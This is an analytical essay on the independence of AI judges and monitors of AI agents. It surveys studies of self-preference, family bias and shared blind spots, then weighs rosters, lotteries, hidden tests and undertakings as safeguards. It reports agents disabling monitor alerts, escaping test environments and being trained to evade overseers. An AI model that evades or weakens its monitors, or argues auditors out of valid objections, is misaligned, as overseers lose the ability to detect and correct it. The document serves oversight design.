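Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated a judge's preference for its own answers from its general tendency to vote for losing answers. They took a case where the judge's answer had lost, replaced it with another model's losing answer, and asked the judge to vote again. If a judge votes for its own losing answers 40% of the time and for other models' losing answers 36% of the time, only the extra four percentage points count as self-preference.

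They applied this control to 37,448 comparisons from repeats of four earlier studies. On average, it accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, but the results varied widely between models and tasks.

| Judge and task | Votes for its own losing answer | Excess over other models' losing answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47% | −23 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B, mathematics | 28% | −2 points |
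| Llama 3.1 8B, open-ended instructions | 39% | +7 points |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, multiple-choice exams | 62% | +19 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, multiple-choice exams | 65% | +23 points |

The first row repeats one of the tasks from the 2024 paper, but the preference there is in the opposite direction. In the last two rows, a large preference remains after the control, although each result is based on fewer than 60 questions. Having the judge reason step by step before voting did not reliably reduce the preference.

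In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) also found little self-preference, this time in newer models. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each made 30 sets of 20 story ingredients, chosen from the same 200 ready-written sentences. Every model then scored all 300 sets from one to seven without knowing which model had chosen them. The models wrote no new text, so a judge could not favour its own writing style.

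Seven of the ten judges gave their own sets higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, but nearly every other judge also scored its sets highly. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the sets and the strictness of the judges, the average preference for a judge's own sets was 0.003 points. This excludes two judges that barely distinguished between the sets, giving one of two neighbouring scores in at least 81% of their ratings on each criterion. Including them raised the average to 0.18 points, but a further analysis of all ten that let the preference vary between judges found no significant effect.

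These two studies suggest that models' general preference for their own work is much smaller than early research indicated, but they are less reassuring about oversight. Roytburg and colleagues subtract the votes a judge gets wrong because the question is too hard for it, yet a monitor that approves a harmful action out of confusion still lets that action through. Chae and colleagues remove writing style from the test, although style may be one of the main things that sways a judge.

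### Familiar text

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on ordinary written answers from four families of open-weight models, Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. No model judged its own answers, but each judged answers from another model in its family. Each family's judge compared every pair of answers to each of 194 prompts in both orders, which produced 9,312 judgements in total.

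The researchers kept the answers the same and changed the judge. Qwen's answers, for example, received 62% of the available support from the Qwen judge and 54% from the other three judges. Across the four model families, answers received an average of 6.7 percentage points more support when the judge was from the same family. A simpler method, which compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, made Qwen look very biased and Yi not biased at all, mostly because Qwen wrote better answers.

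The preference did not shrink when the researchers controlled for human ratings of the answers, although the human raters often disagreed with each other. A 6.7-point lift is larger than most of the gaps between neighbouring models in one well-known leaderboard's top ten, so it could easily change a close ranking. The lift matters less when the models differ greatly in quality.

Familiarity seems to explain much of the effect. A language model can calculate how likely it would have been to produce a given text. For each judge, text from its own family was about twice as predictable per token as text from other families. Adjusting for this difference cut the family effect by 61%, though the researchers don't claim that this proves familiarity is the cause. They also found that swapping the order of two answers changed the winner in 55% of pairs.

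The newest evidence is *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which compares how different judges ranked the same answers to medical questions. It finds that every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did. The bias ranged from 0.32 to 2.94 on the study's rank-based measure and did not depend on which models wrote the best answers. The result also varied with the method of measurement. One GPT judge, Terra, gave its own answers lower scores than other judges gave them, yet ranked them above 94% of competing answers. Terra seems to have scored all answers strictly, and other models' answers more strictly than its own.

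A judge from another company would remove much of this preference, unless it was related to the model it was judging in a less obvious way. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts. They then trained copies of two smaller models, from Mistral and Qwen, on each set of answers, and had the three large models judge these "students" against one another.

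The score measures how much more a judge favours its own student than a rival judge does. If GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate and Gemini gives the same student 40%, GPT-4o's figure is 20% above the average of the two, which is 50%. The score for a pair of judges averages this percentage across both of their students. Every pair that included Gemini scored between 16% and 28%, while the pair of GPT-4o and Llama scored close to zero. Those two judges may not have favoured their students, or their preferences may have been so similar that comparing them hid the bias.

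The judge's bias toward the student model grew with the share of the student's training data that came from the judge. A model built by one company can therefore write like another company's judge. Outsiders would struggle to spot the connection, because most developers don't disclose their training data.

### Shared blind spots

A judge model can also approve a wrong answer because it would have given the same one. This can happen without the judge favoring its own output, and hiding the author's identity or rewriting the text would not prevent it.

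Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, set out to measure this kind of similarity. The difficulty is that two accurate models agree often even if they have nothing in common. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will match on 82%. The researchers build on an earlier measure that counts only agreement beyond that level:

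similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models match on 91% of questions when chance would produce 82%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Zero means no more agreement than chance would produce, and one means complete agreement. Goel and colleagues' version also accounts for whether the models choose the same wrong answer and how confident they are.

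In one study, nine AI models judged the answers of 39 models to 8,707 hard exam questions without an answer key. Qwen 2.5 72B marked 71% of answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model from the same developer, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The weakest correlation came from one of the most capable judges, so more capable judges may be less biased toward similar models, though even this judge still favored them.

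Choosing a checker from another company would not reliably solve the problem, because the pattern held for similar models from different developers as well as for models from the same one. Goel and colleagues also found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. The judge models they tested all date from 2024, so it is uncertain how strong the effect is in current models. But leading developers still train on much of the same public text, which gives their models some of the same misconceptions.

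A second overseer adds less when it misses the same faults as the first. Suppose a developer's own monitor and an outside one each miss 10% of serious faults. If their misses are unrelated, only 1% of serious faults will get past both. If the outside monitor misses half of what the developer's monitor misses, 5% will get past both. An outside model with a slightly worse record but different weaknesses could therefore be the better choice.

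### Training and prompts

The developer can also influence a judge directly. In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues showed each judge several sets that it had previously scored about equally. The judge had chosen some of these sets itself, and other models had chosen the rest. The researchers labelled each set "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", and half the labels were false.

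| Who really chose the set | Average score when labelled as the judge's own | Average score when labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

All ten judges gave higher scores to work labelled as their own. The label changed the score by about 0.4 points out of seven, and the work's true source made almost no difference. A monitor told that it is reviewing another copy of itself might therefore be more lenient, although judging story ingredients is very different from judging misconduct. Leaving out the label would be an easy precaution for the developer.

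A monitor's instructions also define what counts as misconduct, how suspicious an action must be before the monitor blocks it, and which cases it sends to a person. A developer can change the number of reported incidents by adjusting any of these, even if the agents behave as before.

Training is harder for outsiders to examine. If a company trains all its models to treat a certain shortcut as acceptable, its monitor may not flag an agent that takes that shortcut. None of these experiments tested that possibility. Such a test would require models that differ only in the standards their developer taught them.

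A judge model from another company would be trained differently, so it might flag things the developer's own models pass. But the developer would still write the prompt, select the records and set the threshold. HireVue had much the same control over its outside audit because it set the scope and decided who could read the results.

The developer would still choose the judge, and judges differ widely in strictness. In Chae and colleagues' blind test, Claude Opus 4.7 gave other models' sets an average of 3.50 out of 7, while Mistral Large 3 gave them 6.02. A company looking for a lenient accountant has to go by reputation, but a developer can run every available judge on the same outputs and keep the most lenient one. Outsiders would not see the discarded scores unless the developer had to report every judge it tried.

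## The three designs applied to AI overseers

A developer can choose an AI overseer for its leniency and alter it afterwards. Disqualification, undertakings and rosters could limit these powers, but the existing rules cover people and firms, so each design needs new terms. Researchers have proposed some of these terms. Those given below without a named author are extrapolations from the human cases, and nobody seems to have tested them.

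### What changes when the overseer is software

The hope of more work and the threat of a fine can influence the company that supplies an AI overseer, but they can't influence the software directly. The company may want to sell the developer other products.

| | Human auditor | AI overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to please the firm | Fees, future work, a job | None of its own, but its supplier may have one |
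| Ways the firm can change its verdicts | Pressure, persuasion, replacement | Retraining, new instructions, a higher alarm threshold, replacement |
| Cost of replacing it | A tender, then months of learning the business | Sometimes little more than a change of settings |
| Memory of past approvals | Yes | Only what the developer lets it keep |

The alarm threshold is probably the easiest of these to abuse, because a developer can have an honest reason to raise it. At the scale of Anthropic's monitor, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would wrongly stop more than a million actions a month.

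AI overseers also have some advantages over human ones. An accountant who excused a borderline practice last year has a reason to excuse it again, but an AI overseer that keeps no record of its verdicts doesn't have that incentive. An investigator who doubts a verdict can rerun the same version on the same records, or change one detail and see whether the verdict changes.

The overseer may also need protection from the models it monitors. Ghaffary (2026) reported in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* that OpenAI had found its own agents weakening an internal monitor and turning off alerts during coding tasks. A rule that binds only the developer's managers would not prevent this.

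### Which models count as relatives

A categorical disqualification would bar an overseer with a listed tie to the model it checks. Five ties could go on the list.

| Tie | What the rule would forbid | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | A copy of a model checking that model | A little extra training changes the weights but may hardly change the behaviour |
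| Base model | An overseer adapted from the same general-purpose model | Developers may not disclose what they started from |
| Training data | An overseer that learned from the monitored model's answers | Most models share a great deal of public text, so the rule can cover only some data |
| Supplier | Any overseer the developer makes or sells | Another company's model may make similar mistakes |
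| Ownership | An overseer from a company with a stake in the developer, or the reverse | One investor may hold stakes in several AI companies |

Some evidence supports the bars on base models and suppliers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors match substantially more often when the models share a developer or base architecture.

In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) propose grading independence instead of simply declaring it. They score an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three questions: who controls the auditor, which technical components the auditor shares with the audited system, and who could have altered the evidence. The lowest score is the overall grade, so an auditor appointed by a regulator would get 0 if it ran the developer's model on the developer's account of events.

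If either side withholds the origins of its model, the score for shared components cannot exceed 1, because "unknown is not independent". The disadvantage of secrecy then falls on the party that can end it. Without such a rule, a ban on shared base models would mainly catch the companies that disclosed them.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also use their scheme to calculate how often reviewers would report faults that an AI agent has missed in its own work. An outside firm using the agent's own model family would report 8.9% of them for the type of fault where it does worst. An internal team using another supplier's model, fixed rules and tamper-proof records would report 51.6%. The researchers chose the values behind these figures rather than measuring them. They assumed that 90% of a same-family reviewer's misses share a cause with the agent's, compared with 5% for the most independent reviewer,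 so their assumptions largely determine the ranking.

Ownership is the hardest tie to write a rule for. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, says that no frontier AI company should own or govern an embedded evaluation organisation. If lawmakers extended this rule to the models those organisations use, it would exclude most of the strongest ones.

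The forum also has a longer standard for evaluators, AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the standard requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's ownership but does not expressly bar a competitor's control. He also says its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. These gaps would also matter for AI overseers, because the person who writes the instructions and sets the threshold may be hoping for a job with the developer.

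Even a complete list of ties would not limit what the developer does after the appointment. The developer could give an unrelated model lenient instructions, and the model would still pass every test in the table.

### Promises about versions, thresholds and training

Undertakings can cover what happens after the appointment. An AI system cannot make a legally enforceable promise, so the developer and the overseer's supplier would have to give the undertakings. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose an independent registry that would tie each AI system to an identified legal person. Ghanem and Al-Bander would require a named human to sign every audit and would give that person authority to withhold the opinion.

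For one appointment, the developer might promise the following:

- It will keep the overseer's version, instructions and threshold fixed for a set period.
- It will not train the monitored model against the overseer's verdicts.
- It will log every change in a place that neither its staff nor its agents can edit.
- The overseer's reports will go to an outside body at the same time as to the developer.
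- The monitored model will not be able to argue with the overseer without supplying new evidence.

The first promise is easy to check. The developer can give the outside body a digital fingerprint of the overseer's files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. Comparing this code daily with the code for the files in use would reveal a change within a day, whereas prosecutors might not learn for years that a company had broken its promise not to hire its monitor. The fingerprint has to cover the instructions and threshold as well as the model.

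An overseer appointed for a fixed period can still become less suitable as the monitored model changes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write and test software, recommends using different models for the two jobs and remeasuring their independence after every update. The fixed period should therefore end when either model changes substantially.

The second promise matters because training could teach agents to avoid the overseer's attention instead of avoiding violations. Suppose agents commit 1,000 violations a year and the overseer catches 800. The developer then trains them to avoid being flagged. They commit 600 violations the next year, but the overseer catches only 200. Reported violations have fallen by 75%, while undetected ones have doubled from 200 to 400. KPMG did something similar when it used leaked inspection plans to improve the files inspectors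 would see.

This promise has a drawback, because a developer that finds its agents breaking rules will want to train them not to, and the overseer's reports are the obvious training material. One compromise would be to train against one overseer and measure the result with a different, unrelated one.

Logs need outside verification because the monitored party may control the computers that hold them. Ghanem and Al-Bander give their second-highest evidence score to records that the system signs and an outsider can check for later changes. But an authentic record can still be incomplete. They cite a company that had to exclude 82 of 3,413 web addresses from its own measurements because its software may have read only part of each page, although nobody had tampered with the records. Each log should therefore state what it covers and whether the recording finished.

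The last promise responds to an experiment in Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?*, which used 150 borderline cases involving purchasing, system access, and disclosures about AI models. In each case, one AI system had made a decision without quite enough evidence, and a second audited it. When the first system could not reply, the auditor wrongly approved none of 25 decisions. When it could reply, the auditor dropped a valid objection in 12% of cases without receiving any new evidence. A reminder to stay independent cut this to 4%.

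The experiment is small, but if the true failure rate without a reply were also 12%, there would be only about a 4% chance of seeing no failures in 25 cases, so the replies probably did make a difference. The author suggests that an auditor should withdraw an objection only if it receives evidence that meets it or explicitly drops the requirement and explains why. He admits this is strict, because a better explanation of the same facts can sometimes be a good reason to change one's mind.

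### A roster with a lottery and hidden tests

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, give a detailed plan for taking the choice of overseer away from AI companies. They wrote it for evaluation organisations, but most of it could apply to the software those organisations use.

One body would decide which organisations qualify as evaluators, and for which kinds of work. A separately governed administrator would collect compulsory fees from AI companies, assign the evaluators and pay them. If several evaluators qualified, the administrator would choose between them by rotation or competitive selection. A company could object to its evaluator only by documenting a conflict of interest or a missing qualification. Evaluators would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more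 failures.

The administrator could exercise judgement, so this is not quite random assignment. The limit on objections is still valuable because it lets a company reject an evaluator that helped build its system but not one that was strict last time. Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations that might benefit from such a scheme, although they acknowledge that most of the institutions it needs do not exist yet.

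For AI overseers, each roster entry would have to combine a model version, its instructions and its threshold, with a supplier accountable for the whole. Changing the threshold would create a new entry. The central fund could pay the supplier for each record the overseer reads, whatever the verdict.

A lottery can assign AI overseers more often than Gujarat's board can assign factory auditors, because a computer can draw a different overseer for every record. The developer would then have less to gain from adapting its agents to one overseer, and no supplier would depend on one draw a year.

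The lottery needs backchecks, as it did in Gujarat. Kalkar and colleagues propose hiding simulated cases in evaluators' normal work so that the evaluators cannot tell which cases are tests. The administrator could do the same with AI overseers by mixing known violations and known harmless actions into the records they read. It would need both kinds, because an overseer that flags everything would pass a test containing only violations.

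OpenAI already tests its monitors on known cases. When it replayed the record of the Hugging Face attack, its new system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* says this was more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face in the original attack. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI knew about the attack when it built the system, so the test is a poor guide to how the system would handle an unfamiliar one.

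Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that OpenAI also uses simulated incidents, including attempts by agents to evade or disable the monitors. OpenAI still writes and grades these tests itself. Under a roster, an outside body would keep its own secret test cases and retire each one after use, so that neither the developer nor the overseer's supplier could train on them.

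### Five overseers

An invented example shows how the designs can work together. A developer's agents commit 1,000 violations in a year. Five overseers are available, and they miss 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30% of violations. All five raise false alarms equally often, so the developer has no honest reason to prefer a lenient one.

A developer seeking leniency picks the overseer that misses 30% of violations, and 300 go unnoticed. A lottery among all five overseers reduces the average to 200. Suppose the two most lenient overseers are relatives of the monitored model, and a rule bars them. The developer then picks the overseer that misses 20%, and 200 violations go unnoticed, the same as the lottery's average. If the authority combines the bar with a lottery, the average falls to 150.

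An accurate bar therefore does as well on average as a lottery. But the lottery is riskier if the authority holds it once a year, because the developer has a one-in-five chance of drawing the most lenient overseer. If the computer instead draws an overseer for each record, the year's total will fall between about 175 and 225 around 95% of the time.

All these results assume that the overseers do not change after the draw. If the developer could then adjust the threshold so that each overseer missed twice as many violations, the lottery would average 400 missed violations. That is worse than letting the developer choose freely from overseers it cannot alter. A lottery without an undertaking could therefore achieve very little.

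The result also depends on related models being more lenient overseers than unrelated ones, which may not be true. A developer's own model could miss fewer violations because it is more capable than the alternatives.

| Overseers that the bar removes | Missed if the developer picks the most lenient | Average missed under a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 200 |
| The two that miss 25% and 30% | 200 | 150 |
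| The two that miss 10% and 15% | 300 | 250 |
| Any two, with equal probability | 275 on average | 200 on average |

In the third row, the bar removes the two best overseers. The developer can still pick the worst one, and the lottery is less effective than it would be without a bar. If kinship is unrelated to leniency, as in the last row, the bar helps slightly when the developer chooses and not at all under a lottery.

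Experiments on model judges suggest that belonging to the same model family matters somewhat, but other differences can easily outweigh it. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) compared 24 monitors from nine model families and found that they differed greatly in skill, while pairing monitors from different families did not measurably improve detection.

Hidden test cases are more direct, because they let the authority measure an overseer's leniency instead of inferring it from the overseer's relatives. If the authority removed the two overseers with the worst scores, it would get the results in the second row of the table, whoever made those overseers. The test cases should include violations by the monitored developer's own models, since an overseer may be strict with most models and lenient with its relatives.

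Detecting a small difference between overseers takes many test cases. If one overseer misses 20% of violations and another misses 25%, the worse one would appear at least as good about 22% of the time with 100 cases each, assuming their misses are unrelated. With 1,000 cases each, this would happen less than 1% of the time. Writing 1,000 realistic cases is harder than running the test, since software can read that many in an afternoon.

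Test cases cover only the violations someone has thought of. Barring close relatives of the monitored model from overseeing it still helps with the rest, because a relative is more likely to share the developer's blind spots. A sensible rule might ban copies of the monitored model outright and use test results to decide about more distant relatives.

### Secrecy and security

Developers have good reasons to keep an agent's records private. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Undertakings address this concern best because the developer can run its own overseer and send out only fingerprints, counts and selected reports.

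Disqualification is harder to reconcile with secrecy because it brings in another company's model. Unless that model is open-weight, either the developer has to send its records outside the company or the supplier has to trust a possible competitor with its weights. The model could instead run in a neutral data centre, which could serve every overseer on a roster.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists ways to protect secrets when the evaluators are people, such as vetting, company-managed devices, supervised workspaces and non-disclosure agreements. It also suggests exit clauses that could let a developer withdraw before evaluators publish their findings. Such a clause would be a mistake for an AI overseer under any of the three designs, because a developer that could end the appointment after seeing the verdicts would regain the power the designs are meant to remove.

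An overseer is also one more system for an attacker to exploit. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that monitoring agents carry the same risks as the agents they watch, and that a failure could do more damage if people trust the monitors too much. A roster adds systems to protect, but it limits the harm from one compromised overseer if each record goes to a random member. An undertaking can limit what the overseer may do, for example by letting it pause an action but never start one.

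Route Fifty's *AI auditing AI* (2025) raises the related question of whether auditing models should be open-source, to build public trust, or secret, to prevent exploitation. Anyone can search an open model for weaknesses, including a developer that wants to train its agents to evade it. A reasonable compromise is to publish the overseer's rules and test scores but keep the test cases and the results of each draw secret.

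### Delay

Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between model releases at leading developers, and say that a finding about one version should not automatically carry over to the next. If appointing an overseer took nine months, as it did for some corporate monitors, a developer releasing models at that pace would release about four before the overseer was in place.

Disqualification should cause little delay once developers have disclosed their models' origins. A roster takes time to set up, but if the authority approves overseers in advance, each draw takes less than a second.

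Undertakings could cause the most trouble if the developer needed permission for every change. An agent might discover a new way around the overseer, and the developer would want to fix it without waiting for approval. The undertaking could let the developer make the overseer stricter immediately, but require approval before making it more lenient. This rule would not settle changes that make an overseer stricter about one kind of action and more lenient about another. The developer could make those changes temporarily while the outside body reran its test cases on both versions.

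### Access to a model's reasoning

A developer can see things inside its own model that an outside overseer may not. Business Today describes three layers in OpenAI's system. The first uses activation probes, small detectors that look for patterns in a model's internal activity. Reviewer models then examine the model's reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the full transcript.

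Disqualifying the developer's own monitor could make oversight worse if the outside replacement sees only the final actions. Suppose the developer's monitor misses 15% of violations with full access, while an unrelated model would miss 10% with the same access but 25% if it saw only the actions. Disqualifying the developer's monitor without giving its replacement full access would then raise the miss rate from 15% to 25%.

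A roster has the same weakness and one more. A probe works on the internal activity of a particular model, so an authority cannot simply swap probes between developers. The developer will probably have to keep running its own probes and commit to leaving their settings unchanged and sending their alerts to the outside body. An overseer chosen at random could then read the transcripts, including the model's reasoning, as a second layer. Giving it the probes' alerts would help it find violations, but it should also read some records that the probes did not flag, to find what they missed.

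### Few suppliers

The example assumed five capable overseers, but there may be fewer. Suppose only four companies make models capable enough to be overseers, and all four also develop frontier AI. Each developer would have three possible overseers if the rule only barred models from checking others made by the same company, but none if it barred every frontier developer's models.

The narrower rule seems better for now. Two rivals might judge each other leniently, but hidden test cases would help to detect this. An undertaking would be the easiest design to use in a very small market because it needs only one capable model, but it would let the developer choose that model.

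The plan by Kalkar and colleagues could enlarge the market by spending part of the compulsory fund on training, shared testing methods and other help for new entrants. Some checks need no AI. For example, a short program can detect an attempt to edit a protected log, and anyone can inspect and rerun it. Ghanem and Al-Bander allow simple checks like this, as well as groups of models from different suppliers, to earn their highest score for technical independence. Simple checks can't replace judgement about ambiguous behaviour, but they reduce the number of questions that depend on a few AI companies.

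### Errors shared across the industry

All three designs could fail if most AI models miss the same violations. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that errors match more often among accurate models, as Goel and colleagues had found with a different measure. Choosing more accurate overseers could therefore make them less independent of one another.

Ghanem and Al-Bander give a formula for the chance that two reviewers both miss a fault:

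chance both miss = *a* × *b* + *r* × √(*a*(1 − *a*) × *b*(1 − *b*))

Here *a* and *b* are each reviewer's chance of missing the fault, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. If two overseers each miss 20% of violations and their misses are unrelated, 4% of violations get past both. With a correlation of 0.44, about 11% get past both.

That correlation comes from a study they cite, in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent judges would. At the same correlation, an unlimited number of overseers would provide less information than two and a half independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that the judges in that study rated text rather than audited agents, so the figure may not apply to AI overseers.

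Mixing models still helps. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites one experiment in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. It also cites a study in which combining models improved reliability, but by less than half as much as it would have if the models' errors had been independent.

Suppose none of the five overseers can recognise a kind of violation that makes up 8% of the total. A bar on relatives would only change which overseer misses these violations. An undertaking would keep an overseer that misses them for the length of the appointment, and a lottery would choose among five that all miss them. Running all five on every record would still miss at least that 8%. Hidden test cases would reveal the problem only if their writers had already thought of that kind of violation.

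People can sometimes notice what the models miss, so each design should include human review of some randomly chosen records. But reviewers may rely on error-prone AI to get through the material, as the Hugging Face investigators did. So people should read at least some of the sampled records without an AI summary, even if they can read only a few.

Reports from outside the developer could also help. A company whose systems an agent has broken into may notice the damage without knowing anything about the overseer. If a regulator collected such cases and added them to every roster's hidden tests, all overseers could be tested on violations that one of them had missed.
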